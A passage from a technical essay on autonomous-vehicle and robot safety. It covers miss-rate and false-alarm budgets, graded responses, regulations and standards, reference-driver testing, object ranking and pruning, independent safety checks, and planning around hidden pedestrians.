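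Suppose a developer assigns a tenth of that budget, 10^−8 deaths per hour, to children who run out from between parked cars. Suppose also that a car meets such a child once in 1,000 hours, and that one miss in ten is fatal. If m is the permitted miss rate, then

(1/1,000) × m × (1/10) ≤ 10^−8,

so m can be at most 1 in 10,000. A hazard that a car meets ten times as often would need a miss rate ten times lower, if misses were equally deadly.

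Deaths caused by overreaction count against the same budget. If one needless hard stop in a million led to a death, perhaps because a motorcyclist was following too closely, a car that made 36 such stops an hour would use 360 times the budget. On that assumption, a tenth of the budget allows one needless hard stop every 100 hours, and passengers would probably want far fewer. These inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testing whether a car has met a rate of 1 in 10,000 is harder still.

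### Responding by degrees

So far the car has had only one possible response. Weak evidence is more useful when the car has several responses, because a mild one does little harm if it proves unnecessary. The next table keeps the prior of 1 in 100,000 and the 1-to-10,000 harm ratio for slowing down, and adds illustrative figures for two other responses. The last column shows when each response has the best average result.

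| Response | Cost if there is no hazard | Harm averted if there is one | Best when the evidence favours a hazard by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed but look longer | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2 to 11 times |
| Slow slightly | 1 | 10,000 | 11 to 3,000 times |
| Brake hard | 300 | 20,000 | more than 3,000 times |

A car that could only brake hard or do nothing should ignore any evidence weaker than 1,500 to 1. If it could also look longer or slow slightly, it could start looking longer at 2 to 1 and slowing at 11 to 1. With those options, it should wait for 3,000 to 1 before braking hard, because slowing slightly already averts half the harm.

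"Looking longer" might mean running a slower, more capable model on part of the image, or moving sideways in the lane to see past a van. This helps only if the car still has time to act on what it finds. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts an example from Nesse and colleagues in which an impala hears a sound too loud for a mouse but not clearly a lion's. Investigating would identify the source but take time, while an all-or-nothing panic response has the advantage of speed. A car with no time left to investigate has the same reason to react immediately.

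Slowing slightly preserves that margin. The EU regulation includes a calculation of how much warning an automated car needs in order to stop for someone who enters its lane. It allows ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full deceleration, which it sets at β = 6 metres per second squared. For a car approaching at speed v, the required warning works out as

t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2.

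At 50 km/h this comes to 1.41 seconds, during which the car would cover nearly 20 metres at its original speed. At 40 km/h the figures are 1.18 seconds and 13 metres. Slowing by 10 km/h cuts the distance needed by a third, and the car can do this before it has determined whether anyone is there.

Many household robots do little harm even by stopping completely, so they can act on very weak evidence of a hazard. But a robot that is helping someone out of a bath or carrying a pan of hot oil may do harm by stopping. Its designers have to estimate how much harm a miss or an overreaction would do in each task.

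### What a checkable requirement contains

An inspector can't test whether a robot follows an instruction to "respond safely to pedestrians", because the instruction doesn't define failure. A testable requirement needs at least the six elements below, shown with invented figures for a city car.

| Element | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard class | A child on foot entering the road from between stopped or parked vehicles |
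| Operating conditions | Streets with limits up to 50 km/h, day or night, wet or dry |
| Latest acceptable response | Full braking within 0.4 seconds of the child becoming visible |
| Permitted miss rate | 1 in 10,000 encounters, counting late responses as misses |
| Permitted false-alarm rate | One needless hard stop per 1,000 hours |
| Minimum progress | Journeys at most 10% longer, on average, than with a careful human driver |

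The table specifies a hazard class so that good detection of lorries can't make up for poor detection of children. It also sets a time limit, since otherwise braking as the car struck someone could count as a success. Progress is required because a robot that never leaves its dock has no misses and no false alarms, and a car that always drives very slowly might meet every other requirement in the table.

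The word "needless" also requires a definition. A car that slows because a child at the kerb looks about to run is responding to a real hazard, even if the child stays put. Inspectors should judge the response by the information available to the car at the time, or they will count justified caution as error.

The EU regulation shows how precise a law can be. It requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must instead reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An inspector can check both requirements, but neither sets a false-alarm rate. The regulation also requires the car to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow, but sets no numerical standard for this. These figures come from the 2022 text, which the Commission amended in March 2026 through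 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

Even precise figures can measure the wrong thing. The 20 km/h rule measures how much a car slows before impact, but the danger to a pedestrian depends on the car's speed when it hits her. In the Santa Monica collision, to which EU law did not apply, the Waymo car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, a reduction of about 18 km/h if it was only just under 6. It would have had to hit the girl at about 4.6 mph or less to satisfy the rule. A car that braked from 60 km/h and hit her at 40 would satisfy it, though it would be far more likely to kill her. A separate provision requires anticipatory behaviour around hidden pedestrians, which should favour the slower car, but it sets no figure.

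### Standards and reference drivers in 2026

The main safety standards describe how to set requirements like these but mostly leave the numbers to developers. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the dangers that ISO 26262 leaves out, which arise when every component works as designed but the design can't cope with the scene. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings, and it has a clause on specifying acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. A revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

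Overreaction counts as a danger under this approach. ISO's 2019 forerunner, published under the same title, gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. It also has an annex on working out an acceptable false-alarm rate for such systems. Emergency braking in an ordinary car backs up a human driver, who can still brake if the system misses something, so its makers can set a high threshold for braking. A driverless car has no such backup, so its developers can't simply copy that threshold.

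ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers using it derive requirements for an AI component from several sources, including the safety requirements assigned to the component, a definition of the inputs it will meet, and failures found during operation. They could therefore use it to turn a permitted miss rate for the whole car into one for its pedestrian detector. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates. It argues that existing standards do not provide that breakdown for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. This is the hardest step in the budget above, where the developer had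 to guess how often children run out and how often a miss would kill.

UL 4600 lists topics that a developer must address in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough. UL, the organisation behind the standard, states that it has no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not set acceptable levels of risk. Philip Koopman, who helped write it, told Mobility Engineering Technology that "acceptably safe" means a loss rate that is acceptably low but not zero. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* gives the example of a developer arguing that a vehicle avoids pedestrians because it will "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and stop if it can't. For rare hazards, detection is the difficult part, and the developer has to supply evidence for it elsewhere in the case.

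The UN's rules rely on safety cases too. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that countries in the agreement that the United States belongs to are expected to start the process of adopting the rules, but can decline by giving written notice of their reasons. Connected Automated Driving reports that the central principle of the January draft is that a system must pose no unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The draft did not prescribe a single performance metric, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

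There is still no agreed way to measure a competent and careful driver. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposed clarification. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply the concept, and no single approach would count as better than another. The agenda for a working-group meeting in The Hague on December 7–11, 2026 still includes "competent and careful driver assessments", and the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

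One way to make the concept measurable is to simulate such a driver. Waymo does this with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger as it develops. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no human drives like that all the time. When other Waymo researchers put the model into reconstructions of fatal crashes, as the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

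The model's reaction time comes from recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. It is shorter when the surprise develops quickly, so a car that swerves suddenly into the lane produces a faster response than one that drifts in. After that delay, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that NIEON's braking, which builds up at a constant rate to a maximum, resembles that of an earlier Japanese model of a careful driver.

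Waymo then runs its own software through the same simulated conflicts. To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. This must hold within each group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with pedestrians. A collision with a child counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues chose the lower figure because their injury model did not account for age.

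A reference driver provides a benchmark for each scene, including those where no driver could have avoided a crash, which a fixed rate cannot do. But every test contains a real conflict, so a car that braked hard at every shadow would not be penalized for it. The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car, and Kusano and colleagues did not estimate the risk that a sudden stop creates for traffic behind. They also did not weight the conflicts by how often they occur, so the results can't be converted into crashes per hour. Waymo also uses other methods, including simulated deployments based on ordinary driving, which could reveal overreactions.

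The comparison also starts only when the conflict begins, so it does not show whether a careful driver would already have been going slower. Waymo's 14 mph estimate for the Santa Monica collision has the same limitation.

### Who sets the price of a miss

Counting a miss as 10,000 times worse than a needless slowdown made the arithmetic easy, but that ratio is far too low when the miss kills someone. If a needless slowdown delays one passenger by ten seconds, 10,000 of them take 28 hours, and hardly anyone would accept a child's death to save that much time. Comparing seconds of life with seconds of delay is crude, but it gives a sense of scale. A nine-year-old has perhaps 70 years left, or 2.2 billion seconds, which equals about 220 million slowdowns. If slowing down would remove a 1 in 10 chance of killing a child who ran out, the car should slow whenever the probability of such a child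 exceeds about 1 in 22 million. The prior of 1 in 100,000 is already more than 200 times that threshold.

On those figures, the car should slow for every row of parked cars without waiting for evidence, so the calculation now determines the car's ordinary speed on that street. Each further reduction in speed adds more delay and prevents less harm than the last, so slowing further stops being worthwhile before the car reaches a standstill.

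Some people object to accepting any severe harm to reduce delay. The EU regulation requires automated cars to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". As an absolute rule, this would make any chance of a death, however small, outweigh any delay, so C / B would be zero and the car could never set off. The Commission can hardly have meant this, since the same list of duties includes not disrupting traffic. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, as quoted by MarkLines, required that the system "shall not endanger" anyone, which no moving vehicle can strictly guarantee.

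A more workable version of the objection sets a ceiling on the risk to any group of people and allows trade-offs between risk and time only below it. Planning software can treat such a ceiling as a constraint. This would also address a weakness in the EU definition of unreasonable risk, which compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle. Under that definition, a car could hit more children than human drivers do and still be acceptable if it prevented enough rear-end collisions. Somebody would still have to choose the ceiling, and a strict priority for life can't settle cases where either choice puts a life at risk, as when a robotaxi hesitates and blocks an ambulance.

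Developers now make most of these choices. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and careful human driving where such data exist, and the approval authority checks the resulting case. Waymo decides how fast NIEON reacts, and has chosen a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. Developers are well placed to make these choices because they have the most data and can tighten their targets as the technology improves. But the company and its passengers gain from every second saved, while much of the risk falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it. Lawsuits and the threat of losing a permit give the company reason to take that risk into account, but deaths are so rare that a badly chosen threshold could go unnoticed for years.

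A regulator could at least require companies to disclose how many overreactions they will accept to avert one harm. Even a company that has never written this number down has set one by choosing a threshold for reacting. If its cars slow down only when the odds of a hazard exceed 1 in 1,000, it is treating the harm averted as worth no more than 1,000 needless slowdowns.

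## Ranking what is in view by its effect on safety

A threshold for reacting helps only with objects the robot has examined, and a car on a busy street can't examine everything around it equally well. Software that predicts movements or interprets gestures usually handles one road user at a time, so its work grows with the number of road users. *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation* (Refaat, Ding and colleagues, 2019) cites a method of predicting pedestrians' paths that took 0.5 to 1.2 seconds with only ten people in the scene. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 17 metres in that time. Planners also have limits, since 20 pedestrians who might each take any of three paths create about 3.5 billion combinations to plan for.

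A network that spends the same effort on every part of its input delays the parts that matter for safety. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as "priority inversion".

Refaat and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, built a ranker to decide which road users to process with slow, accurate models. For examples of correct rankings, they replayed recorded drives in simulation, applied the slow models to every road user, and logged which ones made the planner brake or move aside. In tests on about 11 million planning cycles, the ranker put one of the most relevant road users first 86.9% of the time. A rule that mainly favoured whoever would reach the car's path soonest did so 21.9% of the time. The ranker takes about half a millisecond, so the car can rank every road user again before each new plan.

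Engineers can base a ranking on where people look, on simple geometry, on a network's attention weights, or on tests that remove an object and compare the plans.

### Where drivers look

Eye trackers can record a driver's gaze without anyone labelling hazards by hand. In *Where, What, Why*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) combined four collections of gaze recordings into 69,980 samples and added descriptions of what drivers were looking at and why. They note that in routine driving people look mostly at the vehicle ahead or at the point where the road vanishes. Labelling every frame would have taken a lot of work and added little, so they kept only moments when the scene or the driver's attention changed noticeably.

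Gaze should be more informative just before a crash. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) showed 30 licensed drivers two-second clips from 100 dashcam videos and asked whether an accident was about to happen. Half of the videos led to one. The earliest clips began 6.5 seconds before the event, and the latest ended half a second before it. They scored the answers with F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing here would score about 0.5.

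The drivers' score rose from 0.46 on the earliest clips to 0.88 on the latest. Five vision-language models improved much less. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, started ahead of the drivers at about 0.55 but reached only 0.62. The drivers' lead became significant about 3.5 seconds before the event. Around then, their gaze patterns shifted in the accident videos but not in the ordinary ones. The image regions that most influenced one model, InternVL-3, matched human priorities well when those priorities were stable, but poorly when people changed where they looked.

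Emphasising the regions that drivers had looked at hardly helped the models, raising scores by about 4% for those with downloadable weights and by less than 1% for the others. Telling the models in words what to watch raised scores by about 7%. In the accident videos, a closer match with human gaze was not associated with more accurate answers. But the gaze comparison only ranked seven categories, such as vehicles, people and road surface, so focusing on the wrong car counted the same as focusing on the right one. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

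### Distance and time to collision

Geometric rules need no training and are easy to check. One such rule, time to collision, is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres from a stopped van and approaching at 10 metres a second has two seconds. But the formula predicts no collision with a child standing at the kerb, because she is not on a collision course until she steps into the road.

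An even simpler rule flags everything within a fixed distance. *RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two such rules, with limits of 5 and 10 metres, on RiskBench, a set of 6,916 simulated driving scenarios. The 10-metre rule found 62% to 89% of the risky objects, depending on the type of scenario, and had a false-alarm rate of 15.2% in harmless scenes. It scored higher overall than four methods that first forecast each object's path. However, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, about half the 1.41 seconds it needs to stop under the EU formula.

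### Attention weights against removal

A transformer computes attention weights anyway, so using them to rank objects costs almost nothing. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested whether they identify the objects that affect the driving. They used PlanT 2.0, a planner that takes a list of nearby objects instead of camera images and outputs a planned speed and path. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted each object from the list in turn and ran the planner again. They defined the relevance of object o as

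R_o = max(Δv_o / 2.0 m/s, ADE_o / 1.5 m),

where Δv_o is the change in planned speed and ADE_o is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. If removing a slow lorry raised the planned speed by 5 metres a second and shifted the path by 0.3 metres, its relevance would be 2.5. The two divisors allow for noise. Merely reordering the list changes PlanT's plan, and 99% of those changes are smaller than 2.0 metres a second and 1.5 metres. An object therefore counts as relevant only if R_o is greater than 1.

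Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then ranked the same objects by attention and flagged those above the first sharp drop in the ranking. They tried three ways of combining weights from different layers, and none was best on every measure. The table gives results for adding up the weights across the network, the method that found the most relevant objects.

| Scene | Found when one object was relevant | Found when two were relevant | Share of flagged objects that were relevant, when one was flagged |
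|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, single lane | 98.3% | No such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

When two objects mattered, attention found about one of them on average. Between about half and three quarters of the objects it flagged had no measurable effect on the plan. Even these figures overstate how well attention performs, because the first two columns of results use a low threshold for a "sharp drop" and the last uses a high one, and no single threshold achieves both sets of results.

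Much of attention's success on simple roads came from its tendency to flag whatever was directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT learned this by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. At one junction, attention picked out a car ahead that was already leaving and missed one crossing PlanT's path. Other networks' attention weights may be more informative, but engineers would need a removal test to find out.

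### What influences the plan and what should

A removal test measures how much an object influences the planner, which can differ from how much it should. If a planner fails to respond to a child in the road, removing her from the scene doesn't change its plan, so her measured relevance is zero. A ranker trained on that result would learn to rank children like her last.

The noise allowance of 2 metres a second, or about 7 km/h, also hides smaller responses. If PlanT slowed by 5 km/h as a precaution near a pedestrian, the test would record no effect. Removing objects one at a time also fails when two hazards call for the same response. If two children stand side by side in the road, the car has to stop for either, so removing one leaves the plan unchanged. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, give the example of a car waiting behind another at a red light, where removing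 the car in front would not make the driver go.

Engineers can better identify which objects should matter by hiding an object from the planner but leaving it in the simulated world, then checking whether the car hits it. This test matches a stricter definition that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite from other researchers, under which an object is relevant if failing to detect it could lead to a collision. Engineers can also take the reference plan from a slower, more capable system, as Refaat and colleagues did, though their ranker can still have the same blind spots as the planner that supplied its examples.

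### Identifying the risky object

Objects can also be ranked by their effect on a human driver. Li, Chan and Chen define a risky object as one that influences the driver's behaviour, and call the task of finding it risk object identification. They prefer this to using gaze, which is noisy and may not land on the object that made the driver react. They trained a network on recordings of real drives to predict whether the driver would go or stop. For each scene in which the driver stopped, they then erased one vehicle or pedestrian at a time from the video. The object whose removal most increased the network's confidence in "go" counted as the risky one.

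Training needs only a record of what the driver did, so nobody has to label the hazard. But the method located the right pedestrian in only 36% of test frames where the driver had reacted to one, compared with 93% accuracy in congestion, where the cause is usually the vehicle ahead. *DROID* (2021), a successor, models the driver's decision process more fully but still learns only from the driver's response.

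Rarity limits this approach too. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026) describes a dataset of 4,691 clips of real driving around San Francisco, covering ten kinds of risk. Only 90 of the samples involved a parked car with an open door. The approach also mislabels a hazard that a driver overlooks without coming to harm, because the recording shows no response.

RiskWorld learns from hazards marked in simulation instead. It predicts how each object's position relative to the car will change over the next three seconds and turns the prediction into a risk score. It had the best overall F1 on RiskBench, 63.0%, and the lowest false-alarm rate, 2.1%. In collision scenarios, however, it flagged only 40.4% of risky objects, counted frame by frame, while the 10-metre rule flagged 62.4%.

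The alarm threshold probably explains part of that. Li, Ge and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1, a measure that counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The underlying ranking was much better, with the risky object scoring highest at the critical moment in 98.0% of collision scenarios. That moment may be too late to brake, but the result suggests using a lower threshold when the score only decides which objects get more computing time, since a false alarm then wastes only a little processing.

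Fixed thresholds can also make an object near the threshold flicker between risky and safe. Fu and Chen (2026) address this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction*. Their system predicts when each object will be risky over the next eight time steps, a prediction they call a risk tube. To set the tube's margins, they measure the network's errors on scenarios held back from training and find the error q that only a chosen share, α, of cases exceed. A new risk score of at least 1 − q counts as risky, a score of at most q counts as safe, and anything between is ambiguous. They calculate q separately for different kinds of risk.

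In simulated scenes with several risks, the tubes covered the whole dangerous period for 82.7% of risky objects, compared with 62.5% for a fixed threshold. Fu and Chen also used the tubes to decide which objects within 10 metres should trigger a braking alert. This cut the average number of alerts from 54.3 to 28.4, closer to the correct number, 21.6.

The technique, conformal prediction, guarantees an average error rate if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-back ones. With n held-back cases, the smallest error rate it can usefully guarantee is 1/(n + 1). To guarantee the miss rate of 1 in 10,000 from the illustrative requirement for a city car, a developer would need 9,999 held-back examples of that hazard. Fu and Chen's dataset has about 1,000 scenarios, of which they held back a tenth.

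### When a filter hides the hazard

A ranking becomes more dangerous when software uses it to discard objects. Li, Ge and colleagues tested this by giving a simulated planner only the objects each method selected.

| What the planner received | Collisions in interactions with other road users | Collisions in obstacle scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All objects | 0% | 0% |
| Only the true risky object | 0.4% | 5.3% |
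| Objects RiskWorld selected | 1.1% | 24.2% |
| Objects within 10 metres | 6.2% | 26.4% |
| Objects selected at random | 7.7% | 48.1% |

RiskWorld did best of the automatic methods in obstacle scenarios, but the car still crashed in almost a quarter of them. Even when the risky object was chosen perfectly, the car had crashes that it avoided when the planner used the full list of objects. A likely reason is that steering round an obstacle also requires information about the traffic beside the car. The planner may also perform poorly in scenes much emptier than those it was trained on.

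If a filter passes a share k of hazards and the later stages catch a share d of those, the system catches a share kd of all hazards. A filter that drops 1 hazard in 100 produces a miss rate of at least 1%, however good the rest of the software is, which is 100 times the rate in the illustrative requirement. Looking again a moment later may not help, since a filter's errors can persist from frame to frame as a detector's do.

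Developers of vision-language-action models are adding filters of this kind to make the models run faster. These models divide each image into patches, and pruning discards the patches that seem redundant. *Prune2Drive* (2025) reports that its method kept few patches from an orange bus and three white vehicles because large areas of one colour look alike. *ST-Prune* (2026) describes a dangerous scene in which a driving model answered that there were no risks to the car when either of two older methods had pruned the images. One of those methods kept a comparable number of patches around the vehicle that mattered, but also too many background patches.

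Robot arms have the same problem. *ActPrune* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prunes image patches before the main vision network processes them. In the view from a fixed camera, it keeps patches along the arm's expected path and some other meaningful ones. In the view from the wrist, it discards patches that have not changed, after allowing for the camera's own movement. The first rule could discard a hand reaching in from the side, and the second could discard a hand resting still beside the work. *When and What to Prune?* (2026), which describes another pruning method for robot arms, warns that pruning may remove evidence needed in rare situations. Such a loss would barely change average task scores because these situations are rare.

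### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to process every object and use the ranking only to decide how carefully. Refaat and colleagues' system still processes low-ranked road users, using models that need less computation. If the ranker places a child too low, the system still estimates the child's position and predicts their path, although both may be less accurate.

A robot can also reserve some of its computing for regions that nothing has singled out. Sakib, Hu and Abdelzaher (2025), in *CSRAP*, describe a camera system that inspects the whole image at intervals, for example once every ten frames, and in between examines only the areas around objects it already knows about. It chooses among those objects by an uncertainty score,

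U = v × u × (t − t₀) / A,

where v is the object's importance, u is how quickly its location becomes uncertain, t − t₀ is the time since the last inspection, and A is the accuracy at the image resolution used. The scheduler tries to keep the largest score as low as possible. Because U grows with time, even an unimportant object eventually gets another look. An object the system has never detected has no score, however, and has to wait for the next full inspection. At ten frames a second that could take about a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres.

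A ranker may make the same mistake in every frame, but random inspection gives each scan a new chance to detect what the ranker missed. *Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ancha, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) uses a depth sensor that detects objects only along a surface the robot chooses. A trained network aims some scans at where it predicts known obstacles will be, and the rest go to random places to search for unknown ones. The researchers can calculate the chance that a random scan will detect an obstacle of a given shape, size and position. If that chance were 30%, 26 independent scans would leave less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the obstacle. The guarantee would still fail for a surface too dark to return a detectable signal.

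The strongest safeguard is a collision check that does not depend on the ranking. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a car with two layers of software. The main layer uses trained networks and normally drives the car. The safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm to detect obstacles without identifying them, and takes over if the main layer misses one that the car might hit.

The algorithm behind this check is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.3 metres. The guarantee then covers a child 1.1 metres tall up to 40 metres away, but an object half a metre tall only up to 10 metres away. With the EU regulation's braking figures, a car can stop within 10 metres from about 34 km/h, so it would have to drive no faster than that to guarantee that it could stop for the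 smaller object, assuming the object stayed still.

In the 2022 design, the safety layer can only bring the car to a full stop, which makes the car overcautious even when the main software is working properly. Bansal and colleagues therefore have the safety layer report which limit the main software's plan breaks and request another plan. The car uses the new plan if it passes the check and stops otherwise. This process can also catch a plan that fails to slow for an obstacle the main software has registered. They also let the safety layer use lane boundaries found by the trained networks, under conditions they derive for keeping the guarantee, because a misplaced boundary could make the check miss an obstacle in the car's path.

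The check is independent only if it receives the sensor data before any ranking or pruning. Even then, it can respond only to obstacles the lidar can reach, so it would not slow the car for a child still hidden behind a van.

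## Anticipating road hazards that are hidden or only hinted at

A car can slow down in time for a child hidden behind a van only if it responds to other cues, such as the van itself or a ball that rolls out ahead of her.

A hidden hazard is blocked from view, and there may be no sign that it exists. A precursor is a visible event that hints at a hazard not yet in view, such as a car ahead braking for no apparent reason. An unknown object is visible but belongs to no category in the software's training labels, like a kangaroo when engineers labelled only vehicles and people. To deal with hidden hazards, a car needs to track the areas it can't see and estimate how fast someone could emerge from them. To use precursors, it needs information about their usual causes. To detect unknown objects, it needs a record of what ordinary scenes look like.

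### How fast a car can pass a blind spot

Hazard-anticipation training teaches new drivers to look towards places where someone could be hidden. A planner can also calculate how fast to pass them. Suppose a car can see only d metres of the road ahead, because of a bend or a lorry, and something could be standing just beyond. If the car takes t seconds to start braking and then slows at a metres per second squared, it covers vt + v²/(2a) before it stops. Setting that equal to d and solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see:

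v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

With 10 metres of visible road, a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car must travel at no more than about 30 km/h to stop within that distance. With 5 metres, the limit is 19 km/h. Impact speed rises steeply above the limit. If a child appears 5 metres ahead, a car doing 20 km/h hits her at about 7 km/h. A car doing 30 km/h hits her at about 28 km/h, because it covers more than four of the five metres before it starts to brake.

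Parked cars are harder to deal with, because the nearest hiding place gets closer until the car draws level with it. By then d is zero, and the formula would have the car stop beside every gap. But a hidden child also needs time to reach the car's path. If she comes into view g metres to the side of that path and moves at speed u, she takes g/u seconds to get there. The car can avoid hitting her if it can either stop short of her or get past before she arrives. One of these is always possible if the car's stopping distance is no longer than the distance it would cover in g/u seconds, which means

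v ≤ 2a(g/u − t).

This is the EU regulation's warning-time formula rearranged, with a slower reaction. The table keeps the half-second reaction and the same braking.

| Distance from the car's path when the child appears | Child's speed | Warning | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 5 km/h | 1.44 s | 41 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 5 km/h | 1.08 s | 25 km/h |
| 1 m | 5 km/h | 0.72 s | 10 km/h |
| 2 m | 10 km/h | 0.72 s | 10 km/h |
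| 1 m | 10 km/h | 0.36 s | None |

If the car has to assume that a child could run out one metre away, it cannot drive slowly enough to be safe. Even if it assumes the child is walking, a 200-metre street of parked cars would take 76 seconds instead of 24 at 30 km/h, and on almost every trip there would be no child. Where the road is wide enough, the car can move away from the parked cars and slow down less. For a child walking at 5 km/h, each extra 10 centimetres of clearance raises the highest safe speed by about 3 km/h.

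Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, developed a more detailed speed limit of this kind and tested it in simulation. They assume that someone is about to cross from every space large enough to hide a person. They found that a car would have to slow down dramatically even without worst-case assumptions. Even prudent human drivers usually don't slow down that much. Graubohm and colleagues also point out that standard tests use a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h, although even young children can run twice as fast. That difference alone can lower the limit from 41 km/h to 10 km/h, as the table shows.

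### Planning for someone who may not be there

Occlusion-aware planners continuously make this kind of calculation for every hidden part of the scene. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the term "phantom" for a road user who might be in a hidden area. In its model, phantom vehicles stay in their lanes but may exceed the speed limit, and phantom pedestrians can be anywhere.

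The software places phantoms at the edge of the unseen area, where they could emerge soonest. It then calculates every position each phantom could reach within the next few seconds, called its forward reachable set. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) does this on a grid and rounds the set up to whole cells, so that approximation errors make the car more cautious. It also assumes that hidden vehicles follow the direction of their lane, which rules out many positions.

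A car that remembers what it has seen can rule out more of the places where a pedestrian might be hidden. If it saw that a gap between two vans was empty one second ago, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h can now be at most 1.4 metres into it.

The car only needs to remain able to brake for each phantom, without braking every time. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner built on this principle. The planner considers one hopeful future, in which visible road users behave as predicted and nobody emerges, along with all the places that hidden road users could reach. It then looks for a speed that works well in the hopeful future but leaves a safe response available if someone does emerge. As the car advances and its sensors show that a space is empty, it can drop the phantoms there and speed up. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical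 Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a method that similarly plans an exploration path and a fallback path together.

Nyberg and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the car perfectly detects everything in its line of sight and hidden road users obey the rules. They demonstrated the planner only in a simulated scenario. The problem also occurs on real roads, and they cite three Waymo collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV had blocked the view of the other road user. Reacting quickly after the view clears may not be enough to prevent a collision. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) reports that in 80 simulated collisions of this type between two vehicles, the impact came an average of 1.65 seconds after the vehicles could first see each other. Human drivers take 1.3 to 1.5 seconds on average to respond, which leaves at most 0.35 seconds for braking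 or steering.

### Relaxing the worst case

A self-driving car can avoid crawling by assuming that hidden road users behave reasonably, as in Mobileye's RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a set of formal driving rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the rules, gives the example of a child behind a parked car and warns that without further assumptions the car would drive in an "over defensive" way. For hidden vehicles, RSS assumes a maximum reasonable speed. Under these rules, a collision with a faster vehicle is the other driver's responsibility.

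For pedestrians, this approach again leads to very low speeds. Graubohm and colleagues explain that under RSS, a car avoids responsibility for a collision only if it stops accelerating once the pedestrian is visible and then averages less than the pedestrian's speed until impact. To meet that condition, a car might have to pass parked vehicles at under 10 km/h even when no pedestrian is visible.

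Assumptions about behaviour also determine whom the car protects. In Germany, drivers may generally trust adults, but not children, to obey traffic rules. If a planner assumes every hidden pedestrian walks at 5 km/h, its safety guarantee covers a careful adult but not a running child. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not make such choices alone, because one design decision sets the speed of an entire fleet.

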